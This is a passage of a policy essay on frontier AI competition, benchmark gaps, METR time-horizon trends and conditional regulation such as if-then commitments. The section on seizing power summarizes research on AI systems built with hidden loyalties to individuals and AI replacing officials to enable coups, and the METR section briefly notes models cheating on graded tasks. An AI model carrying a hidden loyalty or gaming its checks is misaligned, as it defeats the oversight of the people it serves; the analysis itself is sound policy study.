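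Most of what the California and New York bills require is meant to reduce ordinary hazards from AI models, not to detect a developer's secret lead. A plan to stop a model from helping someone make a virus is as useful with five developers as with one, and all five would need one. Incident reports and whistleblower protections also remain useful when there are more developers. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which could reveal either an ordinary hazard or a secret lead.

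How much a rule entrenches big companies also depends on its design. Licensing could keep newcomers out altogether, so the objection is strong there. It is weaker against SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

### How close the models are

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top four models were about 97 points apart in early 2025, and that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were 22 points apart in March 2026. Under the standard chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. The higher-rated model would therefore win 64 percent of comparisons with a 97-point lead and 53 percent with a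 22-point lead.

The lead in the rankings kept changing hands. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026 with 1,507 points. By mid-November, it listed Google first with 1,526, followed by Meta with 1,511 and Anthropic with 1,507.

The choice of test also affects which company comes first. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was seventh when IT之家 first listed it on Arena that month, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on an index of benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx, a test of professional work in fields such as chip design and law, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it bad at software engineering. Three companies each led a ranking, and their models had different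 strengths, much as Sacks described in 2025.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In August 2025, the best models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were within 5.3 points of each other. By May 2026, the best from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 4.2 points. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equaled about four and a half months of progress in 2025 and three and a half in 2026. The margins of error are wide enough that even the order of the companies is uncertain.

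The gap between the United States and China did not shrink in the same way. On Arena, the best Chinese model was 5 points behind the best American one in February 2025 and 39 points behind in March 2026. The gap was 18 points in early September and 39 again by mid-November. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI found them an average of three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay on another index, counting from the first day a closed model reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

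The delay was longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an estimate of 6 to 7 months.

| Gap | Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
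| First to fourth place | Arena | 97 points (early in the year) | 22 points (March) |
| Four leading American developers | Epoch AI index | 5.3 points (August) | 4.2 points (May) |
| Best American and Chinese models | Arena | 5 points (February) | 39 points (March and mid-November) |
| Best American and Chinese models | Epoch AI index | 4.2 points (August) | 7.8 points (May) |
| Best closed and open models | Epoch AI index | 3 months (October) | 4 months (May) |
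| Best closed and open models at hacking | AISI tests | 6 to 10 months (January to September) | 4 to 7 months (July) |

### What the scores leave out

Arena measures which answers people like. If two models both write a good birthday speech, voters will hardly notice that only one can break into a corporate network. Companies can also adapt their models to the site, and Stanford HAI cited research suggesting that this may partly explain a high ranking.

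Percentages can be especially misleading. The Stanford report gives the American lead of 39 points in March 2026 as 2.7 percent, but Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing which answers people prefer. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, repeats the Stanford figure alongside Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that evidently measure something different. Those estimates put the gap at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent by October.

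Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind a model is. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, which its Chinese developer had presented as roughly equal to American models two months older. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 scored within 6 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on science and mathematics tests, but such tests had become too easy to separate good models. It trailed by more than 30 points on two tests with unpublished questions, one of abstract reasoning and one of translating software between programming languages. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

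*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The real gap between developers is therefore probably larger than most published rankings suggest, though still less than a year.

Rankings also leave out how much computing power each company has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with much less computing power may match a rival's latest model but be unable to match what the rival does with another ten thousand chips.

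### Does leapfrogging rule out a takeoff?

The lead changed hands often in 2025, which was good evidence that no company had begun a rapid takeoff with the models on sale. But *AI 2027* illustrated how companies could stay close together until AI sped up their research, and how the gaps between them could then widen.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, described how rivals had caught up in the past. One company would pull ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models, and the others would work out what it had done and copy it. Rivals can catch up this way only if they copy an advance before the leader makes its next one.

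A small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and both advance at the same speed. A's AI then becomes good enough to triple the speed of A's research. Over the next three months, A does research that would have taken nine months at the old speed, while B reaches the point at which A sped up. A's lead has grown from three months' worth of research to nine. If B's research now triples in speed too, B will stay three months behind on the calendar, but the difference in ability will be three times as large as before.

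Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model, Moonshot's main release of July 2026, was at least four months behind the best closed models and probably about six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

Bostrom argued that whether a lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff took three months, a developer with a three-month lead could finish as its rival was starting. A narrow gap therefore reassures mainly people who already expect a slow takeoff, and it cannot show that takeoff will be slow.

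The example also leaves out ways for B to catch up. B could hire A's researchers, train its model on answers from A's model, or steal A's model. With more chips or a better idea, B might overtake A during a rapid takeoff, so Sacks was wrong to treat that as impossible. A could protect its lead by keeping its best model private, which would leave B less to copy.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by late 2026, which allows a better test. If such acceleration quickly produces a runaway leader, Anthropic should have begun to pull away. It had not clearly done so by the end of November, when it led one major index but had lost first place on Arena to Google. This supports Sacks's view. However, a company that doubles its speed for four months gains only four extra months of progress, and the gain might appear first in unreleased models.

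### Models the public cannot use

Public rankings compare the models that companies have chosen to release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. When Sacks posted in August 2025, OpenAI had an unreleased reasoning model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so GPT-5 was not a reliable guide to the company's best AI.

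In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave access to selected organizations instead of the public. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend across about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Sacks's evidence from ordinary product releases could not have ruled out a jump of this kind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so even if Anthropic had a lead, it soon had a close competitor.

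The comparison leaves out some systems. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no overall score. A publicly sold model may also be able to do more than its customers see. British and American government testers switched off the safeguards on closed American models to measure their full hacking ability, while the versions sold to the public kept those safeguards on.

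In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models. The announcement prompted Raschka to measure how far behind open models were, and he noted that companies may have reached the leading scores earlier in private. The announcement showed that both companies had private models capable of major discoveries, and it suggests that they were close to each other in private as well as in public, as Sacks would have predicted.

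Relying on competition for safety requires knowing that the competition still exists, and customers and rival companies cannot check this by looking at public models. A rule requiring developers to confidentially report significant internal advances would supply that information, so there is a case for disclosure even if Sacks was right about the balance of power.

### How competition can add to the danger

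A narrow lead discourages caution, because a company that is three months ahead may lose its lead if it spends three months on extra safety tests. OpenAI openly allowed for this pressure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change, but the policy shows how one careless developer can lower the standard for others. Law can help because a test that every company must perform puts none of them at a disadvantage.

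Competition can also reward companies for making their models safer. A bank will not want a model that leaks its customers' records, and a company that supplies one may lose the contract. But the bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the model to start a pandemic, because the victims would mostly be other people.

The number of developers also affects the risk. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American leaders and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 percent chance, a figure invented for illustration, of releasing a model that leads to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98^n for n developers, which is 2 percent for one developer, about 10 percent for five and about 33 percent for twenty. Real developers are not independent, since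 they copy each other's safeguards and mistakes, and a careless monopolist might be riskier than any single smaller developer in a competitive market. The calculation still shows why adding careful companies does not cancel out the risk from a careless one.

Srinivasan's balance of power works best among groups that have something to lose. A company may hold off attacking a rival that could retaliate. A terrorist who wants to spread a disease has no such reason for restraint, and could still use a fifth company's AI model even if four others behaved well.

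Open-weight models make the problem last longer, because their developers cannot recall them or, as AISI pointed out, monitor and ban the people who use them. A model can be good enough for an attacker without being the best. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivaled leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind them at hacking. It never managed to run code of its choosing when given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best models averaged 20 successes.

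The same assessment included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network was weakly defended and had no staff defending it, so the result does not prove that the model could break into a well-run company. But the testers noted that the ability to complete the attack was no longer limited to a small set of models.

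In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 was by then half a year behind the best closed models at hacking.

### What rivals can do for defense

The same delay gives defenders an advantage. Companies with access to the best closed models can look for flaws several months before open models have similar abilities. AISI called this preparation time. The delay is also a reason to have several strong developers, because defenders can choose among them and switch if one company withdraws its product.

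Whether the gap between open and closed models leaves enough time to prepare depends on the field. Several months may be long enough to repair important software but far too short to prepare for an engineered virus. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, though the Firefox case shows that even a short delay can be dangerous. A new vaccine takes much longer to distribute.

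A rule against open models would sacrifice their benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to model weights. Open models also add variety, though this protects people less if developers copy one another so closely that their models have the same flaw.

### AI and the seizure of power

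Researchers have examined a more extreme version of Sacks's greatest fear, an alliance of corporate and state power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI that could replace those people would remove that check.

They described three ways this could happen. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally and not to the law. Someone at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model that governments and armies later used. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

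Competition directly protects against exclusive access to advanced AI. If five companies have similar models, the head of one cannot easily use AI to overpower a country whose other institutions have AI just as good. Sacks's argument is strong on this point, and a rule that concentrated advanced AI in one licensed company or government laboratory could be dangerous.

Competition among similar models gives less protection against a hidden loyalty. An army that bought a compromised model would gain little from four uncompromised ones unless it checked the model first. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommended audits for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of powerful capabilities, and rules against using AI to seize power. Competition also would not necessarily restrain a president who wanted to replace officials with obedient AI. Companies competing for government contracts might each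 accept the work for fear that a rival would. Protection would have to come from law, courts and the military's own rules on what its AI systems may do.

### What evidence would favor each side

The case for relying on competition would be much stronger if developers stayed within a few months of one another while AI was doing most of their research. Independent auditors would have to check this by comparing the developers' private models, because a growing lead might not show in the public ones. It would also help if companies kept up their safety tests when a rival released a better model, and if defenders regularly fixed dangerous flaws before anyone could use open models to exploit them.

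Sacks's argument would be weaker if a leading company's private models were improving faster than its rivals could copy them. A serious attack using a model well behind the frontier would also count against him, even if the leading companies remained evenly matched, because it would show that a balance among companies did not protect the public. Records showing that several developers had shortened their tests to keep up with one another would count against him too.

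## What can one model release show about the pace of progress?

Comparing companies' models with one another does not show how fast the models are improving overall. To judge that, commentators in August 2025 relied heavily on GPT-5. They found its improvement over GPT-4 disappointing compared with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, and concluded that progress was slowing.

### Why GPT-5 was a poor test

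AI companies decide which models get a new version number. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by double-digit percentage points. Obsolete suggested that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5, and that the name would have seemed more deserved. The August 2025 release might then have seemed like a routine update, even though AI would have advanced just as fast.

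GPT-5 was also not the hundredfold increase in pretraining that people expected from its number. In a post quoted by Transformer, Altman said OpenAI had mainly aimed for "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability". Processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5, according to Obsolete. People who judge a model by the hardest question it can answer will miss this 90 percent fall in price.

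A skeptic could reply that OpenAI had increased other kinds of training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He added that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes and failures, without producing any very large jump. His account may be compatible with OpenAI's, which covered only pretraining. His observations are evidence against a sudden acceleration in 2025, but not evidence that AI was advancing more slowly than before.

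The comparison with GPT-4 was also unfair because so many models had come out in between. Suppose that AI's ability, on some measure, doubles every seven months. A model released 29 months after GPT-4 will then be about 18 times as capable as GPT-4, but only 10 percent better than a rival released the month before. Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, most people had been using a chatbot built on year-old technology, whereas before GPT-5 came out in 2025 they had been using models a few weeks or months old. Obsolete counted at least 136 models that had by then outscored GPT-4 on a composite of benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

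Older benchmarks could not have shown another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67 percent and GPT-5 solved 93.4 percent. GPT-5 could have gained at most 33 points over GPT-4, and it gained 26. There was more room for improvement on harder tests such as SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software repairs, where a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

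Scores may still not capture improvements that users notice. GPT-3 could barely follow an instruction, while its successors could hold a useful conversation. Obsolete, which rejected the slowdown narrative, conceded that improvements of this kind become rarer as models get better, because there are fewer new abilities left to gain. GPT-5 could therefore have changed users' daily lives less than GPT-4 did even if technical progress had not slowed.

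### How METR measures a time horizon

A useful measure has to work for both a weak model from 2020 and a strong one from 2025, without the strong one reaching the maximum score. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR proposed using human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

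METR first has people do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow attempt raises the result less than it would raise an ordinary average. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

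The model then attempts each task several times, with tools for writing and running code. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.

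For GPT-5, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 25 minutes. Together they imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, GPT-5 would complete 98 percent of one-minute tasks and about 26 percent of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5's success rate on individual two-hour tasks was often far from 50 percent. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

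### GPT-5 on the trend

Obsolete reported METR's horizon estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR's own page gives the same figure for GPT-5, and a copy of its data in *AI Doubling Rate* lists 8.9 seconds for GPT-3, under the label davinci-002. The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. That gives log₂(300 seconds / 9 seconds) ≈ 5.1 doublings from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and log₂(137 minutes / 5 minutes) ≈ 4.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

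| Interval | Months between releases | Change in 50 percent horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.8 | 6.1 |

By this measure, progress was no slower in the interval that ended with GPT-5. Obsolete said the total increases, 3,230 percent and then 2,640 percent, suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that the second interval was five months shorter. Dividing each increase by the number of months in its interval removes the apparent slowdown.

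The difference between doubling times of 6.7 and 6.1 months is too small to show that progress had sped up. If GPT-4's true time horizon was ten minutes instead of five, the doubling times become 5.6 and 7.7 months, and progress appears to have slowed.

A more serious statistical objection is that the table may overstate GPT-5's improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the easier range, compared with about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

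But the objection does not support the claim that AI was stalling in the summer of 2025, because the best models were already past the easy stretch. Ziegler and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. Less than six months later, GPT-5's horizon was 2.7 times as long, a doubling time of under four months.

Greenblatt also estimated that progress had accelerated, with a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer period. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" at its launch, according to Transformer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that the abilities it measured might recently have improved faster than the long-term trend.

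### What happened after GPT-5

Comparing only two models can give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's next major coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. Taken alone, those two figures imply that the doubling time had lengthened to about 14 months. But METR's range for the new model was 75 to 350 minutes, which is consistent with either a decline or a large improvement, and METR called the result on-trend. The following month it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours.

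In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the choice of tasks alone changed the apparent pace by about a fifth. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The models soon became too capable for the new set as well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by March 2026, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, METR published a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

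*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR found recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the best models could finish tasks about 17 times as long as GPT-5 could 15 months earlier, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

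### How much should one release change a person's mind?

A disappointing release is some evidence of slower progress. People in August 2025 had to judge GPT-5 on what they knew at the time, so the later acceleration does not prove that they should have ignored it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the release should have changed their estimates.

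Suppose that someone in July 2025 gave a 30 percent chance to the idea that AI was advancing rapidly. They thought a modest GPT-5 was 50 percent likely if this was true and 80 percent likely if it was false. These numbers are invented, but they allow for the fact that a company can release a modest product while the field advances quickly. After a modest release, the probability of rapid progress is:

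(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.15 / 0.71, or about 21 percent.

A fall from 30 to 21 percent is a real change but far from a refutation. For the estimate to fall to 5 percent, this person would have had to think a modest GPT-5 was only about 10 percent likely if AI was advancing rapidly. Few people could have justified so low a figure after learning that OpenAI had aimed for a cheap product.

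Under the same assumptions, an impressive GPT-5 would have raised the probability from 30 to 52 percent. Anyone who would have treated an impressive release as a warning, including supporters of regulation, therefore has to accept the modest one as mild reassurance.

Besides the public's reaction, METR's result for GPT-5 was available that week. Suppose this person thought METR was 80 percent likely to find GPT-5 at or above the trend if progress was rapid, and 40 percent likely if it was not. Learning METR's result would raise their estimate that progress was rapid from 21 percent to 35 percent, slightly higher than before the launch.

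Four disappointing models would have supported the slowdown narrative much better than one. If four developers had each released a modest model, and each release was independent evidence of the same strength, the probability would have fallen from 30 percent to about 6 percent. Companies use similar chips and copy each other's methods, so real releases are not independent and the correct figure would be somewhat higher.

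### The limits of the trend

Human working time is an intuitive unit, but METR measures it imprecisely. It estimated that 80 percent of its human testers' attempts took between about one-third and three times a task's true length. A few tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had published, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

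The pace at which METR's time horizons grow is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A consistent error as large as the normal difference between two people's speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would leave the trend intact because it would affect all models equally. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias that grows with the length of the task, which might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers.

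A bigger limitation is that programs score the work. In August 2025, the month of GPT-5's launch, METR reported that AI-written code that passed automatic tests often needed much more work before anyone could use it. A program can check whether a new feature runs, but colleagues also need to be able to read the code, fit it into the project and maintain it. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

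METR's tasks are also unusually well specified, with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. A two-hour task therefore resembles what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the project could do in that time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different, so a long horizon in programming is weak evidence of how well a model can manage a hospital ward.

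The update of November 2026 included work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

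The technology writer Ramez Naam has used data from inside AI companies to argue that the popular charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on Epoch AI's index into an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, at 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours itself, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. But a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

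If the gap were constant, AI would be less useful than the charts imply but would still be improving at the same rate. Naam's more important finding is that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. That would be a kind of slowdown that is visible in ordinary work but not on benchmarks. The evidence for it so far is a few months of data from very few companies.

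Extrapolation adds a separate risk because small differences in pace compound. A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 4,000 hours after two years, or two years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 430 hours, or 11 weeks.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. At the beginning of 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts from weeks earlier already felt "much too conservative". *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold each year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. Tenfold yearly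 growth means doubling every 3.6 months, so the pace had not yet slowed by November.

### What a real slowdown would look like

Progress can be slower than someone forecast without being slower than before. Progress in 2025 fell short of what Greenblatt had thought possible, but by his figures it was faster than in 2024. Anyone who claims that AI is slowing down should compare current progress with a past rate and choose that rate before seeing the next result.

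Detecting a slowdown also takes time. If the doubling time lengthened from 7 to 14 months, the best time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 over the next seven months, and METR's error margins are far too wide to detect that difference. After 28 months, it would have grown fourfold instead of sixteenfold, which would be hard to miss. At the pace of late 2026, the same gap would appear in about 14 months, so a slowdown can be detected sooner when AI has been advancing quickly.

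A reasonable standard for concluding that progress has slowed would be that the best models from at least three leading developers fall clearly below the earlier trend for 12 to 18 months. They should fall below it on several measures that still have room for improvement, including at least one based on real work. If only one company falls behind, it may have made a bad decision or chosen to sell a cheaper product. Scores may also level off near the top of an old benchmark because the benchmark has become too easy.

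The most direct evidence for a plateau would be a much larger model that barely improved on its predecessors, especially if several companies got the same result. GPT-5 was not such a model, so it could not provide that evidence.

If companies kept their best systems for their own research, public models could fall below the trend while the field sped up. METR partly avoided this problem when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, because it had seen internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period in that comparison as March 2024 to October 2025, which includes GPT-5's release. Progress was slower in that period than it later became, but the measurements available in August 2025 showed it running at or above its previous rate.

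## How can regulation follow trends in capability?

It can take a year or more of measurements to tell whether AI progress has slowed, but companies release new models every few months. Legislators who change their minds after each release will mostly be reacting to noise. Conditional rules avoid this problem by stating in advance which duties developers will have if AI reaches a certain level of capability or risk. Legislators can agree on such rules without agreeing on when or whether AI will reach that level.

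Some people who believed the slowdown narrative could accept a conditional rule like this. Sacks admitted in August 2025 that the situation "could change", and his case against frontier regulation would be weaker if it did. The rule would write that caveat into law and make someone responsible for checking whether the situation had changed.

### The parts of a conditional rule

A conditional rule begins with a measurement, such as a model's score on a test of whether it can guide a novice through making a virus. If the score crosses a set threshold, the model's developer takes on a duty, such as guarding the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Someone independent then verifies that the developer measured honestly and carried out the duty. The rule also needs a date for officials to review whether the test, the threshold and the duty still make sense.

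American law already regulates children's products in a similar way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of the federal limit on lead in products for children aged 12 and under. A laboratory measures the lead, and no part that a child can reach may contain more than 100 parts per million. Congress did not have to predict how much lead toys would contain ten years later to set this limit.

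### If-then commitments

Regulation can follow capability through if-then commitments, which Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the protections that a model with that capability would need. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model. Compancan adopt these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them. Karnofsky has a professional interest in the idea. He helped METR develop it in 2023, and his Berkman Klein Center profile lists him as an Anthropic employee who works on the company's commitments.

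His main example was a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagined a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The threshold, which he called a tripwire, might be a chance greater than 10 percent that the model's advice would enable this person to make and release a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model crossed it could offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both would have to give up the model, at least temporarily.

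Nobody can run the ideal test, because it would involve amateurs releasing real weapons. Researchers could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. They could also put volunteers in touch with a human expert playing the part of a future AI, which would show which steps are hardest and supply questions for quicker tests. In 2024 most testers used simpler tests, such as written questions about chemistry and biology. These are better at ruling out danger than at proving it, because a model that fails an easy exam would probably give poor advice on weapons, but a model that passes may still be harmless.

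Karnofsky recommended leaving a buffer, so the duty begins when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. Google had such a buffer in 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which meant Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

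If-then commitments are attractive because people with opposite forecasts can support them. Someone who thinks dangerous models are imminent will expect such a commitment to bring strong protections soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away will expect it to require little more than testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

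He did not expect voluntary promises to restrain companies for long when they could make a great deal of money by breaking them. In September 2024 he thought it was too early for governments to impose particular commitments, but that in about two years they might be able to write rules based on well-tested ones. He thought the method worked best for discrete, preventable catastrophes and poorly for harms that build up through many small events, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

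### What can trigger a duty

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published the California report (Bommasani et al.) in June 2025, less than two months before GPT-5 came out. The report takes no position on any bill. It advises legislators to choose a trigger that fits the purpose of the rule, and then to consider how early a developer can know that it will cross the threshold, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

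Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, does well on those practical criteria. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and the data center operator may be able to confirm it. But compute is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and the total does not reflect how many people use the model or for what. The California report concluded that compute works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

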